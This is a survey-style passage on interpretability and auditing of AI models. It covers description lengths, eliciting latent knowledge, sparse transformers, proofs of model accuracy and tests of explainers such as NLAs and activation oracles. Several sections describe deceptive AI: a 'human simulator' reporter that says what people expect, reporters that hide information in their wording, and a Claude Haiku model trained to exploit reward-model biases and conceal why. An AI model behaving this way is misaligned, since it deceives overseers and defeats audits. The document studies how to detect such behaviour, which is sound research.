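Suppose that each of a subject's activations is a list of 1,000 numbers, that each number takes 8 bits to send, and that the activations encode only a day of the week, as one of seven points on a circle. We have 1,000 activations, with all days equally common, so naming the day for each one takes $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. Defining one direction takes 1,000 numbers, or 8,000 bits. If a tool leaves errors, correcting them takes one bit per number.

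| Explainer | Tool | Explanations | Errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: send the activations | 0 | 0 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| One direction and seven positions on it | 8,056 | 2,807 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,863 |
| Seven directions, one per day | 56,000 | 2,807 | 0 | 58,807 |
| Two directions and seven points in their plane | 16,112 | 2,807 | 0 | 18,919 |

The plane scores best, which is the right answer. A single direction is too simple to rebuild the circle. Seven separate directions, which a sparse autoencoder might learn, rebuild it perfectly, but they take three times as many bits and don't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. A verbalizer with 2.6 billion weights would add about 21 billion bits.

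The result depends on what the receiver already has. If the receiver has a copy of the subject, and the inputs were the names of days, we could send "Tuesday" and let the receiver run the subject on it. This needs no tool, leaves no errors, and takes 2,807 bits in total, but we would learn nothing about how the subject stores days. The same is true of real activations. A receiver with the subject can compute all of them from the input text, so the text is a complete and often very short description of them.

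We could forbid the receiver from running the subject, but then we would be choosing the rules to get the explanation we wanted. Pimentel and colleagues raised a similar objection to description lengths for probes, as do Ivanova and colleagues for maps of the brain. Description length is also hard to calculate for most non-linear tools. Dooms and colleagues chose their kind of autoencoder partly because its description length is well defined.

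### The diamond in the vault

All four views have trouble when the subject has information that people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system includes a *predictor*, which takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve a plan if the predicted footage looks good.

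Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the predicted footage would look perfect. To predict that footage, the predictor must have computed internally that the camera would be showing a picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" In this report's terms, the predictor is the subject and the reporter is an explainer.

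People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that records where the diamond is, and converts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage, and gives that as the answer.

Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when someone needs the reporter. The human simulator is an extreme case of an explainer doing its own computation. The verbalizers that guessed fictional people's countries from their names did something similar.

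### Penalising complexity and computing time

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues looked for other properties that might favour the translator.

One idea is to penalise complexity, because the simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world, whereas the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the translator's size depends on how the predictor represents the world, while the simulator's depends only on people. Finding "the diamond" takes a more complicated rule if the predictor represents the room as atoms than if it represents solid objects. Suppose the simulator takes 100 million bits to describe and the translator takes 10 million, doubling with each new generation of predictor. After four generations, the translator takes 160 million bits and the penalty favours the simulator.

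Penalising computing time looks more promising, though it has a counterexample. The simulator has to infer each answer from the footage, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already computed. The penalty can fail when the training cases are fairly easy for people to reason about, because the simulator's work then stays about the same, but the translator may have to search through trillions of variables in a large predictor. Adding very hard cases, such as encrypted messages, doesn't help if neither reporter can solve them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could make translation reliably faster.

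They also consider penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator needs the finished footage. But suppose a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. It is then clear what people will believe before it is clear whether the diamond will be stolen, so a reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible could say that the diamond is safe.

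These counterexamples are a problem for any fixed limit on how expressive an explainer can be. If translation gets harder as subjects become more capable, any such limit will eventually exclude the faithful explainer while still allowing one whose output matches what people expect. We couldn't tell when that happens from good results with linear probes on today's models.

Translation may not get harder. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, simpler maps began to work as training progressed, though this was a single task in a small model. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may mostly use human concepts, and call their physics example unrealistic. They wanted to find a method that works even in the worst case.

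### Later replies

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each.

One family of proposals would reward a reporter for giving answers that help another AI system. In the most common version, the second system guesses the predictor's activations from those answers, which is essentially how natural language autoencoders work. The counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its wording, or in made-up answers to questions that people can't settle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found little sign of hidden wording in natural language autoencoders, but false details that help reconstruction remain a concern.

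Another family would compress the predictor's state until it contained just enough information to answer a set of questions. This is close to choosing the shortest description, but the shortest code could start from the human simulator's estimate of what is probably happening and drop everything that means nothing to people. It would then repeat people's mistakes. The Center isn't sure that anyone could compute such a code, since the simplest method involves listing every possible state of the world.

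Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an AI system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. It may learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and the two give different answers only when the code has bugs the engineer would miss. If training depends only on the system's behaviour, even perfect feedback can't guarantee an honest system. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, a fully capable system will always copy them.

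The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. It doesn't cover penalties on size or computing time, which depend on more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the difficulty of translation.

Some researchers have continued to work on training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under many different standards of oversight, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalising correctly to an evaluator that was absent from training, and by the theorem, nobody can guarantee that from behaviour alone.

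### Can the limit be a number?

Ivanova and colleagues explain why the number of weights is a poor measure of how expressive an explainer is, even though a limit such as "no more than 10,000 weights" would be easy to apply. A linear and a non-linear map can have the same number of weights but very different abilities. A map that uses only three of its 500 inputs can also have as many weights as one that uses them all.

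They also consider *sample complexity*, the number of training examples a tool needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers can measure it for any kind of tool, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how much the tool can compute.

The best size for an explainer also depends on the amount of data, even when the subject stays the same. In the days-of-the-week example, if we have only one activation to send, using no tool gives the shortest total length. With two to eight activations, a single direction does, and with nine or more, the plane does.

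The task and the layer matter too, as probes of ELMo showed. A researcher can therefore defend a tool for a particular task, subject and dataset by showing that it does much better on the task than on a suitable control, but no single number applies to every case.

Controls would still not expose a human simulator. It would fail on random labels and on an untrained predictor, as a sound explainer should, and it would correctly answer every question that people could check.

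## Explanations that need no separate learned explainer

Without a separate learned explainer, researchers don't have to decide how expressive it should be. Some want to build networks that people can read directly. Others want to turn what they know about a network into a mathematical proof about it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the original model perfectly, we could use it in place of the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them. Adding an explanation model also means debugging two models instead of one.

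Rudin argues that even an explanation that agrees almost perfectly with a model may use different information from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

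Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person to predict rearrest. Three rules about age and past crimes are about as accurate, and a judge can read them in a few seconds. Rudin therefore calls it a myth that interpretability always requires giving up accuracy.

Researchers who explain models after training mostly reply that black boxes are more widely useful. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) note that companies tend to start from an off-the-shelf network because they lack the expertise to design a readable one. They also warn that designers often make only part of a model readable. An attention layer, for example, computes a weighted average, which is easy to follow. But in older language models, a black-box network had already mixed information from different words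 into the numbers being averaged, so a large weight at the third position didn't necessarily mean that the third word mattered.

Rudin's argument also treats an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. Suppose a network correctly picks the largest of four numbers 99.9% of the time. The statement that it is right at least 95% of the time is incomplete but true. The argument works against a second model that gives its own answer for every input, but not against every kind of explanation.

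Her evidence is also strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as ages and numbers of arrests. No one has found a short list of rules that can write computer programs, so a readable language model has to be some kind of network.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to build a network that people could understand without a separate learned explainer. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

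They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could perform it with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted text equally well.

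The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron activates at an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that it does. Correctly predicting an unexpected error like this is much better evidence that they understand the circuit than a tidy diagram would be. They also found that dense models of similar ability make the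 same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. So far, then, there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in language models, although Rudin calls that trade-off a myth.

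### The search for the circuit is trained too

A sparse model has no separate explainer, but researchers still have to find its circuits. Gao and colleagues do this by training a *mask*, a set of on-off switches for the model's parts, so that the model does well on the task with as few parts as possible. Like a trained alignment map, the mask can supply some of the answer itself.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, by a researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicates the main results on small models and then tests the masks. In one task, the model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she", and a circuit of about 10 nodes is enough. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a nonsense rule that the model had no reason to learn. Masking still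 produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time.

Another task was to complete sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her". The mask's training sentences always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name's gender. Many of the circuits used the opposite of the second name's gender and got these sentences wrong.

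These results are stronger evidence against the mask than against sparse training. The replication also set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. One commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which unused parts to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works in the worst case. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) go further in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searching for circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

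Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without using tasks or masks. They delete one weight, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short Python function that identifies those places. The function passes if restoring the weight only where the function returns "true" undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%.

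| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

As with machine-written feature labels, the language model's opacity does little harm, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each function on ten text samples that the language model hadn't seen. But the functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the best case, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no description that passes.

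### Bridges to a dense model

People mostly want to understand the dense models they already use, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a *bridge* before each attention layer and each MLP. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse. Training rewards accurate conversion and good predictions from hybrids that run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other.

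Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. The sparse model and its bridges therefore form a trained explainer of the dense model, so the regress can return. Like other trained explainers, this one can misrepresent the model it explains. This can happen if a bridge does some of the computing itself, or if the two models agree at every bridge but take different steps in between.

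The best evidence for the bridges comes from interventions. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" value from double to single and sent the change across a bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. They describe both results as preliminary.

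Another option is to make the dense model sparser with further training, but this changes the model we wanted to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that the circuits in GPT-2 before and after such training overlapped by only about 40–50%. The method's developers expected this, since they wanted a simpler model and not a copy. But it means that a circuit found in the sparser model is only a hypothesis about how the original works.

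### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) keep the original network and use their understanding of it to prove something about its performance. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers are right 99.92% of the time.

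The simplest way to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy is to try all $64^4$ inputs, almost 17 million of them. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, we can prove without any work that the accuracy is at least 0%. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that is much shorter than trying every input and gives a bound much higher than 0%.

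Gross and colleagues found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 30, 30, 33, then 33 gets about $3.44^3 \approx 41$ times as much attention as each 30. That gives 33 about 95% of the total attention, so the network outputs 33.

One of their proofs uses only the general structure of such a network. For the input 50, 10, 20, 30, the attention head averages contributions from the four numbers, so a mixture of 10 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. If the network is right on every sequence made from 50, 30 and 10, and on every sequence made from 50, 30 and 20, it must be right on this input too. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube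 of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The proof also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which lowers the accuracy it can prove.

Shorter proofs use the explanation. For example, since small numbers get little attention, a proof can treat many of them as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
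| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because the proofs combine worst cases differently. Suppose the network is right whenever the sum of two parts, A and B, is positive. If the largest number is 40, A is +5 and B is −4. If it is 41, A is −4 and B is +5. The sum is +1 in both cases, so the network is right. But a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −8 and can't count either case as correct. The better proof first moves whatever depends on the largest number from B into A, and so gets the correct sum of +1.

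A short proof of high accuracy therefore indicates a good explanation. Like the shortest total description, this standard penalizes an explanation for everything it leaves out. When Gross and colleagues compared networks using proofs of the same length, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks that their simplified account of attention fitted better. The method can also compare rival explanations of the same network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a more complete account of some small networks gave shorter proofs of higher accuracy than earlier accounts.

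### Why a proof checker can end the chain

Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes in a network's weights and puts out a number. The other is a general argument that, for any weights $\theta$ whatsoever,

$$C(\theta) \le \text{the true accuracy of the network with weights } \theta$$

To check the result, a reader has to check the argument once and then run $C$. It doesn't matter who came up with the explanation or how. If Gross and colleagues had wrongly believed that the head attends to the smallest number, the program they built on that belief would have returned a low but correct figure, perhaps 0%. Transcoders and verbalizers don't protect against false results in this way.

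A proof checker is a small program that compares each step of a formal proof with a fixed list of rules. People can read it, and the same checker works for every network. An opaque AI system could therefore write both the explanation and the proof, and people could accept the result without first explaining that system. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross gives this as the reason to want proofs, which would let people trust an automated search for explanations. The 2024 proofs only partly achieve this, because their general arguments are ordinary mathematics written for human readers.

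A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network is supposed to do, such as "output the largest number." Nobody knows how to write "report truthfully whether the diamond is still in the vault" as a formula over a network's activations, so we can't use a proof checker to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

### What has blocked larger models

The number of inputs is not the main obstacle. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, but the proof based on three different numbers takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

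Larger networks have MLPs and more layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the work to small networks whose MLPs earlier researchers had left unexplained or described only by listing every input. But someone still had to study each network and write the proof by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from any crosscoder automatically. This brings back a trained explainer, but a harmless one, since a bad crosscoder only makes the guarantee weaker. The proof works through the network one layer at a time. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible gap between the real activation and the crosscoder's version at layer $\ell$, then

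$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_\ell$ is the new error it adds. Suppose every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers the limit is $0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 10.23$, even if the real errors mostly cancel and stay close to 0.01. For the small story-writing model in the study, the guarantee says something useful about a single MLP layer but nothing about the whole network.

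Proofs about the explainers run into a similar limit. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proved limits on how far GPT-2's sparse autoencoders and transcoders could stray from the model, however the words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms. The gap was much larger in later layers. Training one autoencoder to make the proof easier cut the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features for a sentence were certain to survive a change of synonyms. GPT-2 may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because current methods can't follow a whole set of sentences through the full model.

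Better proof-writers, human or AI, would remove the need to write each proof by hand, but they can't produce a short proof where none exists. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why a network's small errors don't build up. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees. Such estimates might scale better, but a wrong explanation could then produce a wrong estimate.

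## Testing an explainer without understanding it

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so users have to judge a verbalizer by its record, as reliabilism allows. This requires cases where someone already knows the right answer. Researchers create these cases mainly by editing a prompt and watching what the model does, or by planting a secret in a model.

### Predicting what an edit will do

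In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The actual range is 2 to 11. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names caused most of the errors.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected thousands of such cases with an automated pipeline called CHIVE:

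1. The model under study answers several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changed. It runs 10 to 15 of these experiments for each behaviour.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

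The experiments are turned into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved by at most 15. Language models carry out most of the steps, including judging whether each answer shows the behaviour, but the labels come from counting how often the subject showed it. A weak investigator would therefore find less interesting behaviour, but the labels would still be correct.

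To test explainers, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs Opus could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. They repeated the test with two models from other companies. The table shows AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma. An AUROC is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

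| Predictor's evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the subject was Qwen3-8B, or when Opus could consult them more often. They still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each one.

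The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only 3 of 479 true claims, so Opus had to guess from hints. In one case, Gemma was answering a question about streamers on the video site Twitch and looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because it was famous, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

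In another case the NLA corrected a bad guess, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out over the test. The NLA mostly pushed Opus towards predicting "no effect". This lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81%.

The test is hard for tools that read activations, because an activation records one run of the model and the question is about a run that never happened. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar difficulty in using NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Using better NLAs did not improve the judgments, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The CHIVE test also ruled out interventions, since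 changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment.

The tools may still describe the subject's state correctly, but the result undermines the idea that such a description explains why the subject did something. Better predictions wouldn't have proved the descriptions true, because Lek and colleagues found that explanations can become more useful for prediction while containing more unsupported details.

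A common defence of NLAs is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, including the English prompts that got Russian replies. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. For every behaviour, the models included the cause the NLA had pointed to in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models guess correctly. Still, even without an NLA, someone could well have thought to check the training data for mismatched translations.

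### Training a model to answer questions about itself

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including a kind of transcript that wasn't in the training data, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 when it was given the same transcripts.

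The training also generalized to a different kind of question, in which a user gives an opinion on a moral dilemma and the model is asked whether that opinion changed its verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't.

This could mean that Qwen had learned to consult its own internal state, or only that it had learned how Qwen tends to behave. To find out which, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical claims about Qwen, and then on identical claims about Llama. Each time, the other model did as well as the one the claims were about. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones.

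*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B a new role alongside the user and the assistant, the *observer*, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on everything the assistant computed. It first learns to predict facts about the assistant's replies and to infer hidden instructions from them. A second stage uses multiple-choice questions and CHIVE-style edits to teach it to reason before answering.

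The tests covered questions such as whether the assistant had given in to a user's opinion or lied about running code. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, and the article presents this as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps.

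That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two trained outsiders also did much worse than the outside model that read the transcript and had no access to the assistant's weights either. Something about the two trained models or their training must have hurt their performance, and that could explain much of the gap in the original comparison.

CHIVE-style questions contributed little to the observer's best score, since the first stage alone had reached about 0.904. The second stage helped mainly when the observer reasoned before answering. It raised the observer's score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that also reasoned.

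The activation oracle did win one comparison. Given only the user's prompt, it correctly answered 71% of multiple-choice questions about the assistant's coming reply, against 63% for the observer and 48% for an outside model. Activations can evidently help with prediction, although this oracle had been trained to predict behaviour and the questions came from the same project.

An observer still has to be trusted, because it is the same model as the subject, used in a different role. If training gave the model bad goals, they might also affect its work as an observer. The article raises this possibility but reports no tests of observers on models with planted hidden objectives.

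### A motive planted on purpose

To test auditing, Anthropic researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditor, itself an AI agent, succeeds if it shows that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit flaws in reward models.

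In earlier work, auditors using a sparse autoencoder succeeded if the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, and failed if it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an autoencoder works mainly as a complicated search engine, pointing the auditor to incriminating documents without revealing much about the model. This would be little use in a real audit if the documents were rare or no particular document had caused the problem.

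They therefore trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. This is the test in which auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without. The auditors who used NLAs won without access to any training data. Without NLAs, auditors did badly even when Anthropic gave them other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data, while the sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the test. Auditors who could search only the first-stage documents did well without either tool, because searching for "reward model" led them almost straight to the Oxford study.

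The NLA had an advantage, however, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from the audited model's own weights, which already contained the Oxford story. The study's name sometimes appeared in the NLA's explanations, but the verbalizer could have produced it from its own weights. Verbalizers that had learned facts about fantasy characters likewise repeated them when the subject model had not learned them.

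Some evidence suggests that the idea of reward models did not come from the verbalizer's memory alone. An NLA for a later layer started from the same weights, and its explanations often mentioned individual biases but never the broader idea of reward models. If memory alone had supplied the idea, it would probably have appeared at both layers. A cleaner test would apply the same verbalizer to activations from the original Haiku, which was not trained on text about the study. If the explanations still mentioned reward models, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

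An auditor may not care where the verbalizer's answer came from, because a secret revealed by its copy of the weights was in the audited model too. But such an answer wouldn't show that the model's computation involved reward models when it added the chocolate.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports. The researchers added a rule giving more credit for evidence from the model's internals because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand, then made no further changes to the rules. The added rule is reasonable, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing.

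### How sure an oracle should be

A tool that is often wrong can still be useful if it shows when it is likely to be right. An explainer is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with models that each keep one of 20 words secret. They compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence:

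- *Forced choice* scores each of the 20 words and reports the likeliest.
- *Agreement* asks the question 20 times and uses the share of the commonest answer.
- *Answer probability* is the probability the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- *Label scoring* calculates how likely the oracle is to call its confidence "very high".
- *Stated confidence* asks the oracle for a number from 0 to 100.

Each method was tested on each oracle with 6,000 samples, one for every combination of 20 words, 100 prompts and three questions. The table gives the range over four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

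| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement, default setting | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The oracles' confidence ratings were useless for judging whether their answers were right. One oracle output "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong.

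Forced choice is the best method when the auditor can list the possible answers. It found the secret word in a third to a half of the cases where the oracle's written answer was wrong, so oracles can extract more than they write. When the oracle has to answer freely, agreement among its samples gives the most reliable confidence estimate, and five secret words with known answers are enough to tune how much the samples vary. With more known answers, a rescaled answer probability works about as well and needs only one sample instead of 20.

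An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has no list of candidates and no known answers. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case. Agreement and answer probability can still rank answers so that someone can check the likelier ones by hand first, but nobody can tell whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Settings tuned on secret words may not suit other questions, since the best amount of variation differed by a factor of two even among these four oracles.

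### When two tools agree

Without known answers, researchers often check one explainer against another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA explanations with the sparse-autoencoder features active at the same point and generally found strong agreement. But a language model usually writes the labels for such features, and another usually judges whether the label and the explanation match, so the check adds two more opaque systems to the two being compared.

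Whether agreement counts as evidence depends on how the tools make mistakes. Suppose a claim about the subject has a 50% chance of being true, and each of two tools endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the probability to 80%. If the tools' errors are independent, two endorsements raise it to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8^2}{0.5\times0.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2}\approx 94\%$$

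If the second tool always repeats the first tool's answer, its agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. If it repeats that answer half the time and judges independently otherwise, the probability rises to about 86%.

The starting probability matters even more. If only one model in 100 has a certain hidden goal, two independent endorsements raise the probability that a given model has it from 1% to just 14%, and two tools that always agree raise it to only 4%.

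An NLA and a sparse autoencoder are partly independent, because they learn in different ways and only one writes sentences. But they also share several errors. Both read the same activation, which preserves the text, so both can pick up the text's topic even if the subject model doesn't use it. Language models also tend to fill gaps in similar ways, so a grader might accept a broad "Korean history" feature as support for a king the verbalizer invented.

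The results fit this worry, since the explanations agreed well with the features even though they made false claims about the text at a substantial rate. Such agreement can confirm a theme but is a poor check on details. A useful control would be to have a language model summarise the text without access to the activation, then measure how well the summary agrees with the same features. If it agreed equally well, the original agreement would be weak evidence that the NLA had extracted anything beyond the text.

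Tools that train together are an even weaker check on each other. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an earlier system whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Its developer took this as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back worked, not as a sign that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system.

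CHIVE also encountered circularity when it scored open-ended explanations by whether they named the right cause. The trained models improved on this test, but the same pipeline had produced both the test and the training data. CHIVE calls the evaluation "somewhat circular" and treats the result as preliminary. Its main test avoids the problem because the labels come from new answers by the subject and models from three companies made the predictions.

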